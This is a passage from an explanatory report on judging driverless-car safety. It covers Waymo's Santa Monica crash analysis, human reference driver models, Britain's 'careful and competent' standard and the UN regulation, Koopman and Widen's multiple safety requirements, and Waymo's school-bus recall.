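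Scanlon and colleagues object to fixed response times because the right time depends on how the danger develops. A British simulator study provides good evidence for this. Drivers took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond after an oncoming car began to drift into their lane, partly because it might have drifted back. A fixed time of 1.15 seconds would be far too short for them. NIEON can also swerve, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, treats as an advance. The UN model's advantage is that anyone with the speeds and distances can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, whereas two analysts using NIEON will get different answers if they disagree about when a danger became visible.

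### Tests against real crashes and real drivers

Scanlon and colleagues tested NIEON on fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Waymo had already tested its software on the same crashes, which an outside engineering firm reconstructed without knowing that the work was for Waymo. The comparison with NIEON covers the cases in which the software replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

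There were 39 such cases. In three, another vehicle hit the car from behind and the software could not have prevented it. In 20, the software avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. That left 16 emergencies. The software avoided a crash in 12 of them (75%) and NIEON in 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury across the 16 by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

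A difference of two crashes is small, and both crashes were at junctions. All six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. The software and NIEON both avoided every crash in the seven emergencies that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on conflicts. The study is reasonable evidence that the software responds faster at junctions, but it doesn't show an advantage when a pedestrian runs out. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reissued the study through the engineering society SAE International with the same figures, so the 2026 version is not new evidence.

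In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo and three are at Delft University of Technology. Their simulated driver starts by expecting other road users to follow the rules. When they don't, surprise builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then looks for a better plan, which may involve braking, swerving or both. If the new plan turns out badly, the driver can change it again.

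The researchers adjusted this model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car entering the lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a Canadian simulator. This is a better test than comparing the model with the data used to adjust it. But a 0.2-second difference in response time would account for nearly all of the difference between impacts at 6 and 14 mph in Santa Monica, and none of the three situations involved a pedestrian.

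The model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car headed almost straight at them, most participants in the British simulator crashed, and the simulated driver crashed 82% of the time. This makes it a good model of how people drive, but it is less clear that a model with the failings of ordinary volunteers should represent a "careful and competent" driver, which is how Waymo describes ReD. Someone has to decide which of those failings a careful driver would share.

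### Slowing down before anyone appears

The main objection to Waymo's claim is that good drivers prevent emergencies as well as respond to them. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that calling such a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once we consider how a careful driver would have responded to the surroundings. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* applies the point to Santa Monica, where a careful driver who saw a crossing guard, children and double-parked cars would have slowed down before any child ran out.

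Waymo's own figures strengthen this objection. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance. Stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15², or 225. So if the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before it reached the child. The car had left the 15-mph zone about two seconds earlier.

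A human driver would also have benefited from approaching more slowly. In the worked example, a driver with a one-second response hits the child at 13 mph after approaching at 17 mph. Approaching at 15 mph reduces the impact to 5 mph, and at 14 mph the car stops half a metre short. Slowing by 2 mph therefore helps about as much as responding a quarter of a second sooner. Slowing would also have given the child more time to get across, since she was running from the car's left and had nearly reached its right-hand side when it hit her.

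NIEON can't measure any of this. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the model starts from the car's existing speed and position, so the comparison measures only the emergency response. If the car approaches too fast, the imaginary human does too. This is a sensible way to isolate reflexes, and the researchers say that judging how well a car avoids emergencies would need another model. Waymo left out this limit when it told the public that the result was "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its software.

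Waymo's defenders can reply that 17 mph was 8 mph below the limit and that many people drive faster past schools. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports a similar argument from Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, a local parents' group. She saw distracted and speeding human drivers as the most persistent danger to children, and thought more Waymo cars would help make the streets safer. That is a good reply if the alternative is the traffic that now passes the school. But Waymo invited a comparison with a fully attentive driver, who would also have been paying attention before the child appeared.

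Hindsight is a more serious problem for the objection. Everyone now knows which gap the child ran through, so it is easy to imagine a driver who slowed down for it. Drivers pass thousands of parked and queuing vehicles without a child running out, and slowing to 14 mph beside each one would make their trips much longer. But this queue was near a school at drop-off time, and the Waymo had just let out a passenger there, so a careful driver had good reason to expect children between the vehicles. Nobody has published measurements that show whether most careful drivers would have chosen 17 mph or 14 mph there.

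In Waymo's own simulations of Arizona crashes, its software avoided 20 without an emergency manoeuvre and 12 by emergency braking or swerving. The first group suggests that the software can anticipate danger. NIEON tests only quick reflexes, so it doesn't measure the kind of driving that avoided more of the crashes.

### Modelling a driver who expects a child

Researchers have started to model anticipation. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), which the Delft and Waymo researchers built on, simulates a driver approaching a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The driver slows down and moves sideways within the lane to see past the bus sooner. If nobody is there, the driver speeds up again. These actions result from a general rule rather than being programmed one by one. The rule balances making progress and avoiding a collision against the value of finding out more.

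*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) takes a similar approach to hidden pedestrians. In its simulations, a car that ignores what might be behind an obstacle fails to slow down and hits the pedestrian, while a car that allows for someone hidden there scores better on safety measures. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who avoids getting into danger, but the three situations in the published evaluation hardly tested that ability. When Schumann and colleagues removed the model's information-seeking part, its behaviour barely changed, although they found that this part matters when the driver's view is limited.

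A model of anticipation needs an estimate of how likely it is that a child is hidden, and a judgment about how much delay is acceptable to reduce the danger. The bus simulation avoids part of this problem by assuming that any pedestrian present steps out. A driver who expected someone to step out from behind every parked vehicle would crawl through the whole city, while one who never considered the possibility would take no extra care near a school.

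Engineers could find a compromise by recording how experienced drivers with good records approach schools at different times of day. A regulator could then require a driverless car to be at least as cautious as, for example, the most careful quarter of those drivers. Choosing a quarter rather than a tenth or a half would still mean deciding how much delay to accept for more safety, and people who walk to school may disagree about that with people who drive past it.

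### Can a company's own model persuade the public?

Waymo chose the model, decided how strict to make it and supplied the data from its own car. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, noted that the 14-mph figure was difficult to verify because the company had not released a video. Waymo described the model as peer-reviewed, which gives some assurance about the method, but reviewers don't check the figures a company later enters for a particular crash.

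The estimated impact speed depends heavily on those figures. If an analyst judged the danger visible a quarter of a second earlier, for example when part of the child's head first showed beside the Suburban, the imaginary human might also have hit her at about 6 mph. If the human needed a quarter of a second longer to react, the impact might have been at nearly 17 mph. The exact 14 mph figure therefore deserves little confidence until someone outside the company repeats the calculation.

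The more general claim, that the car braked sooner than a person would have, is easier to believe. Exponent's figures for the Cruise crash imply that people usually take more than a second to respond even to a hazard they expect, and a computer doesn't have to move a foot to the brake pedal. Someone could accept this and still think the car should have approached the school more slowly.

Public reactions in Santa Monica reflected people's wider loyalties. Camner mentioned the cars' faster reactions, how strictly they obey stop signs, and the need for better street design. The Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, called the federal investigation a "horrifying wake-up call" and wanted California to suspend Waymo's permit. Besides the crash, its leaders complained about school buses and lost jobs, which a more accurate figure for the impact speed would not have addressed.

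KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records showed this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. Two such contacts hardly affect the company's record with pedestrians, but a parent can't learn from that record whether this car drove properly past this school.

Waymo has released the research code for the active inference model under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can test how the simulated driver behaves. They still can't repeat the Santa Monica calculation without the car's recordings. The NTSB already has video from the car and from a school security camera. If the NTSB calculated the human's impact speed itself, for approach speeds of 14 and 15 mph as well as 17 mph, people could judge how quickly the car reacted separately from how cautiously it was driven, without relying on Waymo's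 analysis.

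## Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard

Britain has decided to judge driverless cars mainly by how they drive, which includes questions like whether the Waymo in Santa Monica should have approached the school more slowly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), this is already the legal benchmark for deciding whether a person is driving safely.

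The Act is also meant to make the roads safer overall, which only crash statistics can show. The government expects this to happen if each car drives carefully. The government is probably right, but Britain has no driverless fleet large enough to test the idea, and even careful cars could make the roads more dangerous if they added a lot of traffic.

### From three options to an Act

The Act resulted from a four-year review by the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland, official bodies that recommend changes to the law. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three possible standards they reported on in January 2022. A driverless car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver.

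The option based on the average driver is close to positive risk balance, and a regulator would need crash rates to apply it. The option based on fault resembles judging crashes one by one, because someone has to decide who was to blame for each. "Competent and careful" describes a kind of driver, so it doesn't specify whether to test a car by watching how it drives or by counting its crashes.

Everyone who answered the commissions' consultation agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. The commissions therefore recommended that the law require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents to its own consultation supported and 39% opposed.

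Section 2 of the Act requires the minister to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Driverless cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. A fleet 10% safer than average could meet the second aim by reducing crashes but miss the first, because Goodall puts a careful driver's crash rate a third below the average.

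### The ten draft principles

The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026. Its ten principles fall into three types.

| Type | What a driverless car should do |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road; keep control at all times; anticipate hazards and respond early; adapt to the road and the weather; behave predictably; respond safely to the emergency services |
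| Fairness between road users | Improve road safety for everyone; interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk |
| Limits of operation | Drive itself only in the conditions it was designed for; suit the territory where it operates |

The conduct principles let a regulator act before anyone is hurt. A car that drives into closed lanes, as Waymo's did in California, breaks the first principle even if the lanes are empty. The principle on hazards covers anticipation as well as reaction, so a regulator could ask why a car passed a school at 17 mph during the morning drop-off. A reference driver model that starts when a child appears can't be used to assess the car's speed before that moment.

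The draft fairness principle is that the cars should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users. This limits how much risk can shift from one group to another but doesn't forbid it. In the invented city where driverless cars cut total deaths but raised pedestrian deaths by half, a minister would have to decide whether that rise was disproportionate. The German ethics commission was stricter, wanting every road user's risk to fall equally. The British consultation also states that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, which is closer to the German view than the draft principle is.

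Under the last principle, anyone who compares a driverless car with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Such drivers are the right benchmark for a careful driver, but ordinary crash records can't provide their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The minister must "have particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and so must weigh them with the other evidence. The principles set no pass marks. The Act would have allowed a standard above that of a careful and competent driver, but the draft makes that level the minimum.

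### Why the draft contains no number

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of drivers. The government decided against one, mainly because it would have too little evidence at the time of approval. Britain has only small trials. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, counted a couple of dozen test cars in the capital that October, all with safety drivers. Twenty-four cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about half a century to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

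Crashes of all kinds are much more common, but a small fleet would still struggle to show that it met the standard. Suppose a pilot fleet covers 5 million miles in a year, on streets where average drivers have 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, about the American rate in the IIHS study. Average drivers would have 20 crashes, and careful ones about 13. If the fleet also had 13, the 95% confidence interval would run from 7 to 22, so nobody could tell whether it drove like careful drivers or average ones. A fleet with only 4 crashes would have an interval of 1 to 10 and would clearly be safer than both groups. The shortage of data is therefore a serious problem for judging borderline cars, where a minimum standard matters most, but not for judging very safe ones.

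The government also doubted that it could find a sound benchmark. Crash rates differ between types of road, there is little local data, and some police forces have had problems collecting data that made their regional figures unreliable. The consultation cites Waymo's record in the United States as evidence that driverless cars can be safer than the average driver, but adds that results may differ for other companies and in Britain.

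Finally, crashes can only be counted after they happen, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a car can't use the number of people it will injure over the next three years.

These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of approval, but they are weaker as reasons to have no target once the cars are in service, because evidence then accumulates. The government already sets such targets for the roads as a whole, and wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. The public could also hold companies to a published figure, which they cannot do with the word "careful".

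But a target set too low would give companies little reason to improve further, and one set too high could keep useful cars off the road. A company could also meet the target by operating only on easy streets. Matching the benchmark to those streets would prevent this, but it raises the problem of local data again.

### How statistics return after approval

Under section 38 of the Act, the minister must monitor the cars in service and publish an annual report assessing whether the fleet's performance is consistent with the principles. Under the draft, monitoring will cover both of the Act's aims. Crash statistics therefore play a much larger part in judging the fleet in service than in approving new cars.

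The government has not yet decided what to measure. A second document from the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) series summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, 65 of them from organisations. Most of those who discussed the annual report wanted it to include collisions or casualties per mile, often broken down by severity and type of road user. Many also wanted it to include early warning signs, such as near misses, harsh braking and broken traffic rules.

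Several industry respondents objected that reporting near misses was neither useful nor practical. One respondent pointed out that human drivers have no comparable record. Near misses therefore can't be used to compare automated vehicles with people, but they can still be used to compare one version of a company's software with the next, which could reveal a new fault long before the injury rate did.

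The draft doesn't specify a crash rate at which a company would lose its authorisation, but regulators can still act on a single event. The government expects the principles to help it judge whether a particular collision fell below the standard and whether to impose a sanction. The British system therefore allows for judging crashes individually, though officials do this rather than the public.

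### What 84 people made of the standard

The government also commissioned six workshops to find out what the public thought "careful and competent" meant, and the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the results. Two consultancies, DG Cities and Reed Mobility, ran the project with the market research firm DJS Research. They held separate workshops for drivers and non-drivers in a large city (Leicester), a small city (Stirling) and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Each group had 11 to 15 participants, who watched a video about driverless cars, questioned an expert, discussed scenarios on cards and sorted different kinds of safety evidence.

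Most drivers thought the majority of people on British roads were already careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't thought it was high. A few changed their minds, including a rural non-driver who connected the figures with the frequent crashes on a local main road.

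When the researchers asked what good driving was, people described behaviour such as anticipating hazards, paying attention, choosing the right speed and being considerate. They rarely mentioned casualty rates and knew little about them. They also agreed that arriving without incident was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way, although that journey would count as a success in crash statistics.

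They did not reject statistics, however. One Stirling driver observed that everyone in the room believed they drove safely and that none of them had known the casualty figures. After that discussion, the group considered such figures an important measure.

When the participants discussed a road incident, they rarely accepted that circumstances excused it, and tended to say that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. This supports Koopman's prediction about how people judge driverless cars. But the organisers had already explained that the standard was high, which may have encouraged strict answers. Some participants argued for leniency. A non-driver in Leicester, for example, said that nobody bans all human drivers after one accident, and that driverless cars deserved the same chance.

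Before and after the workshops, an online survey asked whether the benchmark was reasonable for judging driverless cars.

| Answer | Before (87 people) | After (84 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change seems to have come from people who had been unsure. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines also rose, from 55% to 89%.

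The change is too large to be explained by chance, but the sample was small and did not represent the country, and no comparison group answered the survey twice without attending. The rise therefore shows how these participants responded to the particular explanations and discussions they were given. It can't show what the wider public thinks, or would think after reading a leaflet.

Some of the 72.6% may also have endorsed a stricter standard than the one in the draft. Many people first took "careful and competent" to mean something like average. Support grew after they saw a graph that placed it well above the average driver, as a "golden standard". The researchers recommend telling the public that it matches only the very best drivers. But British law expects every driver to be careful and competent on every trip, and the government claims only that the standard is higher than average.

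### Who people would believe

The second survey also asked which kind of information people would trust most to show that a driverless car was safe. Of the 84 people, 35 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world outcomes such as collision and injury data. Another 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver, and 8 chose evidence from difficult or rare situations.

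People could choose only one answer, and an independent auditor would presumably examine the crash data, so this result doesn't show that they prefer certificates to statistics. The workshop discussions suggest that their main concern was who supplied the evidence. They trusted the transport department and the agency that runs driving tests, and they distrusted the companies, which nobody wanted to see "mark their own homework". Waymo's simulation of the Santa Monica crash is the kind of evidence they were least inclined to accept.

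DG Cities also ran a separate survey, *Safety first?*, which the Department for Transport summarises. Safety was not a priority for many respondents, but the survey found that making driverless cars safer than careful and competent drivers could increase support significantly. The government therefore had some evidence that a higher standard would be more popular, but chose the lower one for other reasons.

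The survey also found that describing the cars' own safety features was more persuasive than pointing to human error. The consultation takes the less persuasive approach, citing human error as a factor in 88% of British collisions in 2020. People have some reason to be unmoved by that figure, because it doesn't show how many of those collisions a self-driving car would have avoided or what new ones it would cause.

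### Does careful driving make the roads safer?

The government reasons that if each self-driving car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. It assumes both that good behaviour in a test leads to a low crash rate on the road and that a low crash rate for these cars makes the roads safer for everyone.

A short driving test works reasonably well for people because an examiner can assume much that the test doesn't cover. Someone who drives sensibly for an hour will almost certainly know not to drive off with a pedestrian under the car. Software can pass the same test and still make that mistake. Cruise estimated that the fault in its cars would risk a serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a 10,000-mile road test would have had at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing it. Simulation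 can produce rare situations on purpose, but only those that somebody thinks of.

Some respondents to the call for evidence similarly argued that driverless cars vary less than human drivers and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. Behavioural tests can show that a car has the skills of a careful driver, but they are poor at detecting a rare fault that every car in the fleet shares.

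The second assumption depends on what the cars replace. Suppose ordinary traffic in a city has 100 crashes a year, and driverless cars have a crash rate a third lower, in line with Goodall's estimate for careful driving. If they replace 30% of the miles, ordinary traffic will have 70 crashes and the driverless cars about 20, for a total of about 90. But cheap driverless taxis could also attract people from buses and trains, and they drive empty between fares. If the driverless cars covered half as many miles as the original traffic but replaced only 30% of it, they would have about 33 crashes, and the total would rise to about 103.

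In this example, total crashes increase once the fleet drives more than a mile and a half for every mile of ordinary driving it replaces. If its crash rate were 80% lower than that of ordinary driving, it could drive five miles for each one replaced before total crashes rose. A stricter standard would therefore allow more extra traffic without increasing crashes. The Act doesn't specify whether "better" road safety means fewer casualties in total or fewer per mile, and a minister could reach opposite conclusions about the same fleet depending on which measure the annual report used.

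Self-driving cars may also change how other people drive. One respondent warned that people might drive more aggressively around a car that was too cautious, and some rural workshop participants worried about the same reaction to cars that followed the rules rigidly. Nobody has shown that this effect is large, but testing the car alone would not measure it.

Still, the government's conclusion is plausible. Cars that are never drunk, tired or looking at a phone should have fewer crashes than the traffic they replace, and Waymo's record suggests the benefit can be large. But approval comes before the evidence, so the annual report has to be good enough to reveal a failure, and the government has to be willing to act on it.

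### Too vague or too low

Some respondents thought "careful and competent" had no objective meaning, and a few added that courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving. A driver at the Stirling workshop complained, "There are 15 different opinions about what it means". If ministers and companies disagree that much, two regulators could watch the same car and reach different conclusions.

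The government has responded by translating "careful and competent" into behaviour that an examiner can assess. The agency that tests human drivers and the agency that approves vehicles have worked together to adapt the driving examiners' assessment framework for driverless cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding definition, under which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Workshop participants liked the similar idea of using the British advanced driving test.

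This deals with much of the vagueness in ordinary driving, though it helps less with qualities such as common sense and intuition, which several participants also wanted. A general standard also lets a regulator condemn behaviour that a precise list of rules would leave out. For example, rule-writers were unlikely to foresee exactly how the Cruise car would move off again, but anyone could see that it was not careful driving.

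Other respondents thought the standard was too low. They argued that it accepted the present number of deaths, that sensors and computers can do better than people, and that the public would expect a clear improvement. One wanted the cars to respond in less than 1.6 seconds, which the respondent said courts consider a reasonable reaction time for a human driver. At 17 mph, a car travels about 12 metres in that time. In the worked example based on the Santa Monica crash, the child appeared 10 metres ahead, so a driver who took 1.6 seconds to react would hit her before braking.

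The government replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above that. Many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for a higher standard also appeared in their descriptions of careful and competent driving. The government also expects that a higher standard would go beyond international rules and delay the cars, so that any lives they could save would be saved later.

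The argument against delay depends on the cars being much safer than the minimum, or soon becoming so. Kalra and Groves assumed this in their model, but the British standard doesn't require improvement. Several respondents suggested reviewing the standard regularly as the technology develops. The Act's wording allows such reviews, which would let deployment start early without making the first standard permanent.

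The lack of a definition is a weaker excuse, because a regulator could set a higher standard where machines have an obvious advantage, such as reaction time and all-round vision, and keep the human standard for everything else. Workshop participants expected roughly this. They wanted the cars to drive like careful people and also to use the strengths of computers.

### The UN regulation

Britain's concern about international rules relates to a new United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation requires a driverless car to be free of unreasonable risk and, as a general concept, at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. It therefore combines the engineers' definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, with a standard that ordinary people can recognise.

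Manufacturers must present a structured argument that the car is safe, supported by simulation, track tests and road trials. They must also have an audited safety management system, record data in the car and report on its performance after it goes on sale. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the draft rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a report in the trade magazine Autohaus, calls the demands on the cars' driving ability modest.

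Unlike UN Regulation 157, the older rule for motorway systems, the new regulation has no single model of a human driver. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), leaves manufacturers to explain how they interpret "competent and careful". They can use a reference driver model, a list of behaviours or both, with no presumption that any approach is better. Britain proposed similar wording in May 2026, according to the same document.

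This flexibility makes sense while engineers still disagree about the models. But two companies can meet the same standard by comparing their cars with different imaginary drivers, one quicker or more cautious than the other, and the approval authority has to notice the difference. People at the British workshops wanted the government to set the standard and someone independent to check it, but under the UN regulation the manufacturer sets much of it.

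The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for such rules, voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026. It held two votes on identical rules under separate treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement, including Britain, recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each member must bring the rules into effect through its own domestic process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

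The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations' treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That many objections are unlikely, since the countries that voted under the 1958 agreement were unanimous. At the time of the vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. The guidance on "competent and careful" will come later. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the official version for consideration in March 2027.

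Britain's statement is also unfinished. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, called the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". By early December, the government had not published its response to the consultation. Parliament must approve the final version, and the government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027. The first annual report to cover a full year of authorised driving is therefore very unlikely to appear before the second half of 2028.

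## Koopman and Widen's proposal that several safety requirements must all be met

Britain's Act aims for driverless cars to drive carefully and make roads safer. Philip Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, would add several more requirements and have driverless cars meet them all. In their view, a car that causes very few deaths is still unacceptable if it puts pedestrians in more danger than human drivers do, or if it keeps breaking traffic laws.

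Koopman and Widen are right that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a dangerous fault that engineers could repair. But they don't specify how strict each requirement should be, and a regulator who banned a fleet for failing any one of them could cause more deaths than the failure itself. Restricting the cars only in the situations where they fail would avoid most of those deaths.

### The eight requirements

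Koopman and Widen proposed six safety requirements in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). Koopman expanded the list to eight in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026).

| Requirement | What the car or fleet must do |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would |
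| No risk transfer | Cause no "substantive" rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Have no unrepaired defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road rules | Obey them unless a reasonable driver would have good reason not to |
| Non-negligence | Do nothing that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Industry standards | Conform to the relevant safety and security standards |
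| Total transport risk | Avoid making travel as a whole more dangerous, for example by drawing people away from buses and trains |

Koopman and Widen want a fairer version of positive risk balance than companies often use. They object, for example, to what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose average traffic has 100 crashes over a certain distance, human drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80, and the same cars driving themselves have 90. The driverless cars have 10% fewer crashes than average traffic, but only because of the automatic braking, and the driving software makes them more dangerous than they would be with human drivers. The human benchmark should therefore come from cars with similar safety equipment.

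Engineers also disagree about which crashes to count. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) expresses positive risk balance as *k* × λ(system) < λ(human), where λ is the rate of injuries and a *k* above 1 builds in a margin. The inequality must hold separately at each of three levels of injury. The calculation leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. Koopman and Widen would count every crash, then separately compare those that were the car's fault. They imagine a fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. Although the fleet is never to blame, something about how it drives is probably causing the crashes.

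The defensive driving requirement covers crashes that someone else starts. If another driver runs a red light and the driverless car has time to stop, Koopman expects it to stop.

The non-negligence requirement applies Koopman's point that a good record doesn't entitle anyone to run a red light. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". That is a good reason to hold a manufacturer liable for a negligent crash, but a weaker reason to keep a fleet off the road, because courts judge past events while regulators decide how people will travel in future.

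Koopman and Widen include following industry standards among their requirements because deaths are too rare to provide useful statistics before launch. Evidence of sound engineering has to be used instead. They find it remarkable that American carmakers, unlike companies in other industries where lives are at stake, don't have to follow their own industry's safety standards.

Total transport risk is the hardest requirement for companies to meet, because they can't control how many bus passengers switch to their cars. Koopman would measure harm per inhabitant instead of per mile, so new journeys would count against the fleet even if they were safe. A reader commenting on his essay objected that people value those journeys, and that society accepts some deaths for the sake of mobility by allowing driving above 40 mph on motorways. This requirement suits a government planning transport policy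 better than a regulator deciding whether to approve a car.

### Satisficing instead of a single score

The rule that a car must meet every requirement is based on satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon proposed almost 80 years ago. Someone who satisfices sets a minimum standard for each thing that matters and accepts the first option that meets them all, rather than looking for the best possible option, as an optimiser would. A family looking for a flat might want two bedrooms, an affordable rent and a commute of under 40 minutes. A very low rent won't make up for a two-hour commute, but once they find a flat that meets all three conditions, they can stop looking.

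Koopman prefers separate requirements to a single score, in which an analyst weights each kind of harm and adds up the results. He asks whether a pedestrian's death should count twice as much as a passenger's, or three times, and whether preventing one passenger's death would entitle a company to ignore some red lights. He doesn't think better weights would solve the problem, because any such score lets better safety for one group offset worse safety for another.

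Satisficing also limits what a regulator can demand. Once a car's crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers, Koopman sees no reason to delay its deployment to improve that rate further. Survey respondents in China and South Korea wanted far more, a fourfold or fivefold improvement.

Simon's idea supports the proposal less when no available option meets every minimum. He was describing how people decide with limited time and information, and he expected them to lower their minimums if they found nothing good enough. A city that rejects a driverless fleet keeps its human drivers, who don't meet all eight requirements either.

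### Ten thousand children on a crossing

Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes driverless overnight, and that road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by a speeding driverless car that had just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this scenario to happen. If it did, he thinks the headlines would be about the children instead of the 30,000 lives saved, and with good reason.

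The example shows that safety depends on more than the total number of deaths. The cars would easily satisfy positive risk balance, yet hardly anyone would call them safe. The example doesn't show that the country should go back to human drivers, who would kill 30,000 more people a year.

It also combines several reasons to object: the victims are children, the danger to them has risen sharply, the cars are breaking the law, and every death has the same cause. An example in the 2024 paper separates some of these. Pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a driverless car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer, so the main objections left are that the cars break the law and that engineers could prevent the deaths. People would be right to demand a repair, but a pedestrian would have little reason to want human drivers back in the meantime.

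In practice, the most important feature of the original example is that all the deaths have one cause. If they all happen in school zones, a regulator can keep the cars out of school zones until engineers repair the fault. Taking every driverless car off the road during the repair would result in about 82 more deaths a day.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken a law that protects children, but have not injured any in doing so. All American states require drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on an undivided two-lane road (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo that approached a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on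 the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought there had very probably been similar incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 cars on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

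A person who received 12 citations for passing school buses within seven weeks would probably lose their licence. But Waymo's cars drove about 14 million miles in those weeks, roughly as far as a thousand Americans drive in a year. Koopman accepts that it is hard to decide how licence points should work when thousands of cars effectively have the same driver. The 12 citations had the same cause, though, which is a reason to treat them as one driver's repeated mistake.

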